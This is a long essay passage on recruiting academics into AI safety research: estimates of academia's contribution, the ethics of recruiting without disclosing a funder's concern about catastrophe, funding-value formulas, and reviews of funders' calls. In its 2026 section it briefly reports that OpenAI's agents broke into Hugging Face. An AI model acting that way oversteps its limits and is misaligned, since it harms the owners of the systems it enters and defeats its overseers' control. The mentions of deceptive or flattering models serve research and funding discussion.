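To illustrate the calculation with invented values, suppose there are 90,000 academics, half of AI research is on capabilities and 2% is on short-term safety. If 5% of the capabilities research helps short-term safety, and 10% of short-term safety carries over, then $SR$ is 0.45%, or about 400 people. After the 80% discount, they contribute as much as 80 people working directly on the problem. Leech counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, only 37 of them full time, so the two groups would be roughly comparable.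 But if only 1% of short-term safety carries over, the academics contribute as much as 8 people. The estimate depends heavily on this carryover rate, which nobody has measured, and Leech has little confidence in the particular figures.

For example, Leech notes that academics invented inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what someone wants by watching what they do. They also developed empowerment, a measure of an agent's influence that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later used in its discussion of side effects. Leech also mentions a Stanford centre for AI safety that worked on many of the relevant topics without referring to alignment or human-level AI.

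One commenter thought the discount should be much larger, because some core problems need focused attention from people trying to solve them. He guessed that the small risk-focused community had done about 70% of the useful work. He also pointed out that Leech's list had nine academic contributions from two decades, and he named two from the risk-focused community in a single year that seemed more important. Leech replied that he had listed only the nine he happened to come across. Another commenter noted that thousands of academics study animals, but nobody concludes that animal welfare therefore gets plenty of attention.

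Even by the sceptical commenter's guess, about 30% of the useful work came from people who mostly weren't trying to prevent a catastrophe. This is encouraging for recruiters because it suggests that scientists can help without sharing the worry. But it also makes the recruiter's contribution harder to measure. If an academic would have invented inverse reinforcement learning anyway, inviting her to do it adds nothing, and the recruiter can take credit only for problems she wouldn't otherwise have worked on.

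## Is it honest to recruit scientists without naming the main worry?

An academic who invents a useful safety method out of curiosity can't complain that a recruiter misled her, because nobody recruited her. She might have grounds to complain if someone who fears a catastrophe invited her to do the work without mentioning that fear.

Suppose a funder pays the statistician to make speech recognisers flag accents they can't transcribe reliably. His main reason is that the same methods might one day make a far more powerful system report when a task is beyond its abilities. Two years later she reads an interview in which he explains this. Whether she can fairly complain depends on what he told her, what she gave up to take the grant, and whether she would have refused it had she known.

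### Leaving out, delaying and denying

The funder may simply have left out his main reason. He said truthfully that the work would help people with accents, and he would have answered honestly if she had asked what else he hoped for. Such omissions are common. A plant scientist can accept a grant for hardier wheat from a foundation whose founder believes that famines topple governments, and few would say he had to tell her about that belief.

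This defence depends on the stated reasons being true and sufficient. "Sufficient" could mean that they make the work worth doing, or that she would accept the grant even if she knew everything else. The speech project easily passes the first test but could fail the second. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists complaints about alignment researchers from people who study present harms such as discrimination. One is that concern about existential risk diverts money and attention from people AI is already hurting. A statistician who agreed might not want to lend the funder her name, however good the project was. If he suspected this and kept quiet for that reason, she could fairly complain, even though everything he said was true.

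She could also complain if the unstated reason affected how he judged her work. Say she spends two years on background noise, which is a sensible reading of the invitation, and he then declines to renew her grant because her methods won't carry over to more powerful systems. The reasons he gave her were true, but he made his decision for a different one. He could have avoided this by telling her at the start that he wanted methods that would carry over, which wouldn't have required mentioning extinction.

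Whether a delay is fair depends mostly on what the scientist commits to in the meantime. If the funder explains his worry at the end of their first conversation, she can walk away having lost an hour. If he waits until she has turned down another job and spent a year learning a new literature, leaving is much harder. Recruiters who plan to raise catastrophic risk later should do so before the scientist makes a decision she can't easily reverse. It is also worse to wait because a committed scientist will be easier to persuade than to wait because the subject takes time to explain.

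Denying the worry is the easiest case to judge. Suppose a scientist asks whether the grant has anything to do with superintelligence, and the recruiter says no, it's just about better speech recognition. That may be an excellent reason for the project, but she asked about his other reasons and relied on his answer. She has grounds to complain even if the truth wouldn't have changed her decision.

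Some funders leave their motive out of the invitation but publish it elsewhere. The nonprofit FAR.AI ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. Open Philanthropy recommended \$49,500 for it and stated on the grant's page that it fell within "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Someone could enter because she liked the puzzle and learn the funder's purpose by looking up the grant. FAR.AI is more direct on its *Grantmaking* page, where it offers academics support for work on "critical AI risks" and names Open Philanthropy as the source of the \$12 million behind the programme.

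### Reasons to tell people early

Disclosing the funder's motive early lets scientists decide whether to work for that funder as well as whether to work on the problem. It also avoids a loss of trust later. A scientist who learns the motive from someone else will probably wonder what else she wasn't told, and she may warn her colleagues.

A recruiter who relies on silence about his motive also needs that silence to last. Suppose he has 20 recruits, and each has a 5% chance per year of discovering the motive and complaining publicly. If these chances are independent, the probability that nobody complains within three years is $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%. These numbers are invented, but a motive that a funder discusses freely with his friends is unlikely to stay unknown to his grantees.

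Recruiting scientists without explaining the main worry may also weaken the field's thinking. *How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA*, a forum post about the effective altruism movement, grants that steering people into useful careers without giving them all of the deeper reasoning probably works in the near term. But it predicts that the movement's thinking will suffer over time, because many members won't have learned to trust their own judgment. This concern applies most strongly to people who will set priorities. A statistician can do one well-defined project properly without mastering the movement's reasoning.

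Naming the worry isn't enough to inform someone, either. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes people who are confused by the case for AI risk but end up believing its conclusions. The post warns that incorrect beliefs can lead to useless research and that bad arguments put machine learning researchers off. It also concedes that people may do useful work without understanding for themselves why safety matters. But to consent, a scientist should know enough of the argument to be able to disagree with it. A single sentence about extinction is too little for that, though adding a good link might be enough.

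### Starting with the technical problem

Hobbhahn met academics who thought AI safety was about fairness, self-driving cars or medical machine learning. In a comment under Hobbhahn's 2022 post, harfe called the confusion understandable given the name "AI safety", and suggested "AGI safety" or "AGI alignment" as "a more honest description of the field". harfe argued that some of these misunderstandings would probably persist if people presented the subject without mentioning existential risk.

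Hobbhahn replied that the name mattered much less than the arguments people made in the conversation. He also said he had never advised avoiding the topic of existential risk altogether, only raising it later, as he often did himself after about half an hour.

It is normal to explain the technical problem before the risk of catastrophe. A surgeon usually describes what an operation is for before she lists the ways it could kill the patient, and few people would call this deceptive if the patient hears both before signing the form. Starting with the technical problem may also leave a scientist better informed than starting with extinction, because someone who has never thought about how a trained model could pursue the wrong objective will have trouble judging a claim that it could cause a catastrophe.

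This defence works well for a long conversation but less well for other kinds of pitch. Many people will leave a poster after five minutes, and in an email or a call for proposals the recruiter can't wait half an hour to bring up catastrophic risk. If 100 people stop at a poster and 30 stay long enough to hear about the risk, the recruiter has left it out for the other 70, though he only meant to delay it, and they may go home with the misunderstanding that worried harfe. A line about the risk at the bottom of the poster would fix this without changing how he opens the conversation.

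### When catastrophe isn't the main worry

Some people would say the academics in Hobbhahn's conversations hadn't misunderstood anything. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that extinction is one safety concern among many, and that work on today's brittle systems is AI safety in the full sense. If she is right, a recruiter who describes a reliability problem is describing part of the field's actual purpose and doesn't need to add that the purpose is really something else.

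Her evidence is the review of 383 papers she did with Gyevnar. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested ways to reduce some specific risk. The review's search terms favoured ordinary engineering problems, so these shares don't show what alignment funders care about. Still, the papers show that a scientist can work on safety, in a common sense of the word, without joining a campaign against extinction.

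Kasirzadeh also thinks the wider view makes coalitions easier to build, because the field would recognise the expertise of people in software security, ethics and safety engineering. She writes that societies may never agree on the probability of extinction, but they can agree that autonomous vehicles should obey speed limits. A recruiter who holds this view can pitch concrete problems without concealing anything.

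The first of the two objections she answers is that fixes for present systems won't scale to superintelligence. She replies that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict rules through decades of learning from failures. This persuades only people who expect us to survive AI failures and learn from them, and much of the worry about catastrophe is doubt that we will.

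The second objection is that talk of extinction helps focus attention and funding. Kasirzadeh accepts that focus has value, but thinks it does harm when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust. She adds that visible short-term benefits can "legitimize and sustain long-term existential risk investments". She says this openly, and she considers existential risk a legitimate research topic. But a funder could adopt her broad definition only because it is a respectable way to fund work on extinction, and should then disclose that motive too.

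People use the word "safety" differently, so unintended misunderstandings are likely. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, see the appeal of simply counting any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, but argue that this definition conflicts with some of the ways safety researchers and organisations think and talk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and presents *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a technical version of their concerns. It also describes the field as heavily influenced by effective altruism, which treats reducing existential risk as a moral priority.

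This history doesn't refute Kasirzadeh, since a field can outgrow its founders' worries. But her argument about what AI safety is doesn't address the statistician's complaint, which is about what one funder was thinking. If worry about catastrophe is his main reason for paying the statistician, a broader definition of the field doesn't change that.

### What outsiders saw in the funding

The fullest outside study of how this field recruits people is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by the technology researcher Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues. They studied how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself by analysing four parts of its culture: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography, a close description of how a group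 lives and works, and credits it with identifying the community's dense networks and shared jargon, and the danger that everyone comes to think alike.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate recruitment with an invented computer science student, whose path they say is close to a very real one. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, and decides to work on risks from AI. She takes a job building language models and spends her spare time reading papers from the AI safety community's forums. Then she realises that the community that influenced her decisions is increasingly shaping how companies, universities, journalists and politicians think about AI.

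Catastrophic risk was what attracted this student, so nobody had hidden it from her, but she discovered late how much influence the community had. A recruiter who talks frankly about extinction may therefore still say little about other important things, such as who is paying and what else they want.

Ahmed said on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that her group began by looking at a grantmaker, the FTX Future Fund. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed the fund, which dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt in 2022. She noticed that the people attracted to the field had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics.

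In another interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said that some computer science professors had used the fund's money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching. They thought of it as a grant from somewhere, and didn't ask what "ideological project" lay behind it. Ahmed gave no count, so it is hard to say how common this was, but it sounds more like professors failing to look than a funder hiding something. Even so, a funder who knows that busy academics rarely investigate their grants can't assume they have read a statement on his website.

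Her other example is more troubling. She and some colleagues had seen people on web forums advise each other to "downplay" or not mention a project's connection to effective altruism. A recruiter may leave out a connection because it seems irrelevant to the work. But if he leaves it out because he expects the listener to object, he is deliberately withholding something he knows matters to the listener.

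When Ahmed first presented the study, Molly Crockett asked whether the community had a culture of disclosure like the one for research funded by the tobacco industry. Ahmed thought it had nearly the opposite. The comparison is a bit harsh, since a cigarette company profits if a study finds that smoking is safe, while a funder worried about catastrophe usually gains nothing comparable from a result. Still, the funder might prefer to support researchers who find deceptive models over those who look and find none. Readers of the resulting papers would have reason to know the funder's views, whether or not the scientist minded them.

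The philosopher Émile Torres said in the same interview that some people use "existential catastrophe" to cover any failure to reach a particular technological utopia, in which a new species replaces ours. A scientist who agreed to help prevent an existential catastrophe might be horrified to learn that her funder meant this. But Bristow and colleagues report the reply that preventing AI disasters is worthwhile whatever else its proponents believe. A funder can reduce the confusion by using plain terms such as "mass death" or "loss of control", and by mentioning the utopia if it is one of his reasons.

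### Can a recruiter still keep quiet in 2026?

It is harder for recruiters to stay silent about the main worry than it was in 2016, because people who run AI companies now discuss the dangers in public. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare for some of the new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

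On 28 July 2026, employees of companies that build frontier AI models published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). One was Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, who had largely left catastrophe out of the 2016 paper. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 and lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as a signatory.

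The signatories want the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes the aim to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI supported the idea as a company, saying in a statement that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

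Signing this letter doesn't commit anyone to a view about extinction. An engineer could sign because she worries about cyberattacks. The signatories were also self-selected, so the letter isn't a survey of opinion inside the companies. But a scientist who follows the news will probably know that many people building AI think it could become dangerous. She still won't know whether a particular funder shares that worry, or whether it is why he wrote to her.

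If one scientist in ten asks whether a project is about catastrophic risk, a recruiter who approaches 20 has an 88% chance of being asked at least once. When asked, he has to disclose his motive or deny it. Even a recruiter who plans never to raise the subject therefore needs an honest answer ready, and he could put that answer in the invitation.

A recruiter who discloses the main worry will still lose some scientists. Ahmed regards much of the talk about AI killing everyone as hype, and Bristow and colleagues note that the companies themselves benefit from the story of existential risk. A scientist who sees that story as marketing may not be reassured by a letter that a thousand company employees signed. She also has the strongest claim to know the funder's motive, because it would make her refuse.

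The funder can tell the statistician its main worry and still use the concrete-problems pitch, which doesn't require scientists to have a view on catastrophic risk or funders to hide theirs. The invitation could describe the speech project and its benefits, then add that the funder also hopes the methods will help prevent a catastrophe from much more powerful AI, and that she doesn't have to agree.

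## How can funders gain recruits and still get relevant work?

A funder who tells the statistician his main worry and gives her the grant anyway is taking a gamble, because her work may turn out to have little to do with that worry. With the concrete-problems pitch, he makes the same gamble on many people at once. A simple formula shows what it depends on:

$$\text{value} = n \times [\,r \times v - (1-r) \times c\,]$$

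Here $n$ is the number of people he recruits, and $r$ is the share of them whose work bears on catastrophic risk. $v$ is the value of a relevant recruit's work after expenses, and $c$ is the money, reviewers' time and attention that each irrelevant recruit uses.

In an invented example with $v = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, a risk-first pitch brings in 10 people, 8 of whom do relevant work. Those 8 add 8 and the other two subtract 0.2, for a total of 7.8. If a concrete-problems pitch brings in 40 people, it matches that total when $r$ is about 0.27, or just under 11 relevant recruits. Nearly three quarters of the recruits could therefore do irrelevant work and the funder would still do as well.

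That result depends heavily on $c$. With the other numbers unchanged, the share that the concrete-problems pitch needs is

$$r = 0.2 + 0.75 \times \frac{c}{1+c}$$

| Cost of an irrelevant recruit ($c$) | Value of the risk-first pitch | Share of the 40 who must do relevant work | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 20% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 27% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% | 18 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 58% | 23 |

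If a recruit who does irrelevant work only uses up a grant, $c$ may be small. It could be much larger if newcomers change what the field's reviewers expect, or if their work makes dangerous systems arrive sooner.

Nobody seems to have measured $r$, $v$ or $c$ for either pitch. Funders count applications and awards, which gives a rough idea of $n$, although some of those people would have done alignment research anyway. Of the other three, $r$ is probably the easiest to estimate. A funder could ask readers who understand the risk to classify 100 finished projects. If they judged 27 relevant, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 27% from 45%. The readers might disagree about what counts as relevant, as Critch and Christiano did about robustness. The value of $v$ is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how much a piece of research changes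 the odds of something that has never happened.

The formula also leaves out the benefit of irrelevant recruits' work to ordinary reliability. A statistician who makes speech recognisers work for people with accents has done some good even if her methods never carry over to anything more powerful. A funder who thinks AI safety was always about reliability would consider such work most of the goal. Anyone who values it can subtract its value from $c$. If it is worth 0.15 per recruit, an irrelevant recruit becomes a small gain instead of a loss, and the share that the concrete-problems pitch needs falls to 16%.

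### Choosing the problems

Funders can raise $r$ most directly by specifying the problems, as UK AISI did for complexity theorists and economists. If they choose well, they also raise $v$. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, suggest comparing problems by importance (the amount of risk that substantial progress would remove), neglectedness and tractability. In their rough ratings of twelve problems, resistance to attack and honesty in AI systems both get the highest mark for importance, but resistance to attack gets the lowest mark for neglectedness and honesty the highest, so one more recruit would probably add more to research on honesty.

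They consider a problem more likely to be tractable if researchers are already making progress on a benchmark for it. This criterion suits the concrete-problems pitch because a newcomer can start at once. But it also favours whatever is easiest to measure, which is the streetlight effect Wentworth criticises.

A funder can also write the severe case into an ordinary problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability $p$ has

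$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines, so 99.9% is three nines and 99.999% is five. A company might be content with a speech recogniser that flags 99.9% of the recordings it can't transcribe. If the funder asks the statistician for five nines, she is still working on speech, but she now needs methods for finding and preventing rare failures, and those are more likely to be useful elsewhere.

### Asking for a written account

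The funder can ask each recruit to explain in writing how her work would reduce the risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a 15-question form for this, the X-Risk Sheet, which researchers fill in for their own papers. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) In the first few answers, the researcher explains how her work should reduce the risk, which failures it addresses directly, what it might improve indirectly, and in what future scenario it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. Other questions are boxes to tick if, for example, the results rest on strong theoretical assumptions or the approach depends on people being reliable. She also names a way her own work could speed up capabilities or bring the danger closer.

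A doubter can fill this in honestly. Applicants don't have to say how likely a catastrophe is, and someone who can't think of a scenario involving mass death may instead describe one in which the research would be highly beneficial. Writing the answers might also help the statistician notice a small change that would make her method more useful for powerful systems.

People who didn't do the research can also write the account. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sheet for a well-known paper by other researchers on adversarial training, a defence against small changes to an image's pixels. They relied on the argument that a system pursuing a flawed objective searches for the objective's weaknesses as an attacker would. They conceded that small changes to pixels may not resemble those weaknesses, and that most companies don't use the method because it lowers accuracy and makes training more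 expensive.

This example also shows that a good account proves little, since *Safetywashing*, which Hendrycks co-wrote, later called much the same argument dubious. An account can make a claim specific enough to test, but someone still has to test it.

Researchers have put very different amounts of thought into their sheets. The sheet in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) answers the opening question in one sentence, saying that the work "builds towards improving institutional decision making and systemic safety". Later answers add that better decisions would lower the risk of conflict, and so reduce the pressure to weaponize AI. Each step is believable, but similar steps would connect a great deal of social science to preventing catastrophe. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), which looks for contradictions in a model's answers when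 nobody can check the answers themselves, is more careful. It claims to reduce the risk only by detecting unsafe systems and recommends no way of building safe ones. The second account is more useful to a reviewer because it states the limits of the benefit.

For the speech project, the statistician could write that a model able to recognise unfamiliar input can request help before it acts, and that this would fail if the model had an incentive to seem confident. The funder can then ask about that possible failure at the end of the grant.

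However, someone who understands the subject has to read all the answers rather than add up the ticks, because the X-Risk Sheet warns that individual answers don't settle whether the work is relevant.

### Checking for a mere gain in capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers take two measurements of any new safety method. One is how much it improves the safety property, and the other is how much it improves general ability, such as accuracy on a standard set of images. (*Safetywashing* later applied a similar idea to whole benchmarks.)

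Suppose that, across ordinary speech recognisers, each extra point of accuracy comes with a half-point improvement in detecting unfamiliar accents. The statistician's method improves detection by 10 points and accuracy by 4. The accuracy gain accounts for 2 of those 10 points, so the other 8 are due to something else. If her method had improved detection by 8 points and accuracy by 16, the accuracy gain would account for all 8 points, and she would simply have built a better speech recogniser. These numbers are invented, but Hendrycks and Mazeika show that ordinary image models get better at detecting anomalies as they get more accurate, and that some methods improve detection without much change in accuracy.

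A funder can make a rougher check before any experiment. One question on the X-Risk Sheet is whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts how well people do the same task as the model. Both predict how well people answer difficult exam questions, so any smarter model may do better on them. They are probably much worse at predicting whether someone tells the truth when lying would benefit them.

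The check mainly keeps $c$ down, because an irrelevant result that speeds up dangerous systems does much more harm than a wasted grant. It has less effect on $r$, because a method for recognising accents, for example, could leave general ability unchanged and still have no bearing on catastrophe.

Some researchers object that they can't study certain safety problems without first making systems more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected problems don't require this, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. Their reply is useful to a funder deciding what newcomers should work on. It might be too strict as a rule for all safety research, since in 2017 it could have excluded the work on learning from human feedback.

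### Pairing recruits with someone who has the risk in mind

A statistician who works with a researcher worried about catastrophe doesn't have to spot every point where the project should change direction on her own. Her colleague can tell her that an odd result about a model's candour is worth three months of work, or that a simplifying assumption has removed the part of the problem that mattered. This should raise $r$. It may also raise $v$, because the colleague can pass useful results on to people who don't read speech journals.

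This help takes up much of the colleague's time, though. An experienced researcher who spends a day a week on each of three newcomers has two days left for her own work, and if the newcomers' projects come to nothing, those three days count toward $c$. The number of such researchers also limits $n$. If 12 of them can each take on three people, the funder can find colleagues for only 36 of his 40 recruits. He would do better to offer this help to people with open-ended grants than to those proving a stated conjecture, who hardly need it.

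The arrangement also requires the colleague to take the statistician's expertise seriously. Otherwise the statistician may learn what worries alignment researchers but be unable to tell them that their tests are badly designed.

### Renewing grants for relevance

The funder can also fund all the recruits and later stop projects that seem irrelevant. Suppose he gives all 40 recruits three-year grants, and only 10 do relevant work. With $c$ at 0.1, the total is $10 - 3 = 7$, which is worse than the risk-first pitch. If he instead reviews every project after a year, he might stop 24 of the 30 irrelevant ones and, by mistake, one of the 10 relevant ones. Assuming value and cost build up evenly over the three years, the total rises to about 7.9, slightly better than the risk-first pitch. He also frees two years' money from each of the 25 stopped grants.

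This works only if the reviewers can recognise relevant research. If they had stopped three of the relevant projects instead of one, the total would have fallen to 6.6, and the funder would have done better without a review.

Publications and citations are poor substitutes for that judgment. Hill and colleagues found that scientists are cited less when they change direction, so a funder who renews grants by citation count will tend to drop the people who moved furthest and keep those who redescribed their old research. Citation counts also undervalue negative results. If the statistician spends a year showing that her method breaks down whenever a model gains by seeming confident, she may publish very little, even though the funder has learned something important.

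For the same reason, he should tell her at the beginning that he will judge renewal on relevance, and what he means by it.

### What two large funders ask

Two big philanthropic funders have recently had to decide how to judge relevance in open calls for technical research. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety, from 2025, offered about \$40 million over five months, in grants that would typically range from \$50,000 to \$5 million. (The organisation has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from a training programme for alignment researchers, its technical safety team made more than \$150 million in grants in 2025.)

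The call relied mostly on specifying the problems. It described 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites and warned that proposals in three areas would face a high bar. Those three included conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Funders can specify the least in these two areas, so the researcher's own understanding of the danger probably matters most there.

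Open Philanthropy encouraged applications from experts and from people who had "barely thought about" the topics. It advised researchers with defined interests to start from the list of areas, which gave them concrete problems. It gave people new to technical safety something close to a risk-first pitch, advising them to start with the motivations behind the work. Those motivations were that AI systems might develop goals that conflict with their developers' goals, and that most current safety techniques may fail on systems far more capable than people.

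The first stage asked for only 300 words, and Open Philanthropy expected to reply within two weeks. It said it "may ask you to connect your proposal to these motivations". So an applicant could find out whether the funder was interested before having to write anything about misaligned AI.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, asks every applicant about relevance. Its 2026 call offers grants in two sizes, up to \$1 million and from \$1 million to more than \$5 million, for one to three years. One thing reviewers consider is whether there is "a plausible argument for why this will meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI systems". For the larger grants, it gives priority to projects that are a primary focus for the lead investigator, which should make it harder to win one by relabelling a side project. It also prefers collaborations between several laboratories,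 but doesn't require any of the partners to worry about catastrophe.

Its list of common weaknesses would help with later reviews. The list includes benchmarks without a credible argument that they measure what they are meant to measure, and proposals that don't explain what success would change or what researchers would learn from failure. A funder who has that explanation in writing can judge a disappointing result fairly.

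Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the agenda behind the call, bases much of its case on failures in systems that people already use, such as flattery and deception. It also compares misalignment with familiar problems in economics, law and control theory, which gives scientists from those fields an obvious place to start. A scientist who doubts catastrophic risk could honestly base the "plausible argument" on present harms. But a project on flattery in chatbots could also pass with little bearing on catastrophic risk. A separate pilot call, listed as *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, is narrower and offers \$300,000 to \$1 million for new methods of detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in models.

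Neither of the two main calls reports what share of earlier grantees did relevant work. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had seen many researchers switch into safety and produce "impactful work", but gave no count. Schmidt Sciences planned to announce its decisions in the summer of 2026, so that round won't produce results for some time. Open Philanthropy expected individual projects to last six months to two years, so some of those it funded in 2025 have probably finished, and it could start classifying them by relevance now.

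### The cost of tight criteria

A requirement that raises $r$ can also reduce $n$. Suppose a long form about existential risk halves the number of recruits in the first example from 40 to 20. The share who must do relevant work to match the risk-first pitch then rises from 27% to 45%. The people who give up may well be the doubters whom the concrete-problems pitch was supposed to attract. A funder who sees only completed applications won't know how many people gave up.

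The funder can reduce this loss by asking for less at first, as Open Philanthropy did, or by doing more of the work himself. The statistician could describe her method and its likely failures, and a member of his staff could write the part about catastrophe, as Hendrycks and Mazeika did for the paper on adversarial training. She should see what the staff member writes, since it will describe her research.

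This takes staff who can judge relevance, and funders don't have many of them. FAR.AI considers only researchers whom experts have nominated, citing "limited evaluation capacity" on its *Grantmaking* page. That saves reviewers' time, but a psychologist whom nobody in alignment has met is unlikely to be nominated. When Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance closed in January 2026, the funder moved some of its staff time from that open call to looking for important gaps itself. Searching this way may lead a funder to better projects, but it is less likely to hear from people it didn't know to look for.

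Tight criteria can also exclude useful ideas. Hendrycks and Mazeika call it simplistic to require researchers to show that all their work reduces risk directly. Research on accidents in other industries has found that disasters often have many interacting causes, including cost-cutting, alarms that operators have learned to ignore, and managers who don't take safety seriously. OpenAI's failure to use warnings before the Hugging Face incident is one example of such a cause. Work on any of these causes could help even if it doesn't prevent a specific failure, so the X-Risk Sheet has a separate question about indirect effects. But nearly all research has some indirect effect on safety, so a funder who accepts every argument based on indirect effects has no criterion left for judging relevance.

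The funder's own list has gaps as well. Open Philanthropy admitted that its 21 areas were biased towards subjects its evaluators knew, and said it expected to fund some work outside them. Such work can be worth funding even when it is unlikely to be relevant, because it may be far more valuable if it is. The formula hides this by using a single average for $v$. Suppose a typical project on the list has a 40% chance of being relevant and is worth 1 if it is. With $c$ at 0.1, its expected value is 0.34. A strange project from outside the list has only a 5% chance of being relevant but would be worth 10, so its expected value is about 0.41. A funder who scores proposals only by their chance of being relevant would reject the second project despite its higher expected value.

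Applicants will be optimistic about the value of their strange projects, and the funder has little to check their estimates against. Setting aside a fixed part of the budget for such projects, perhaps a tenth, would at least limit the funder's losses if those estimates are too high.
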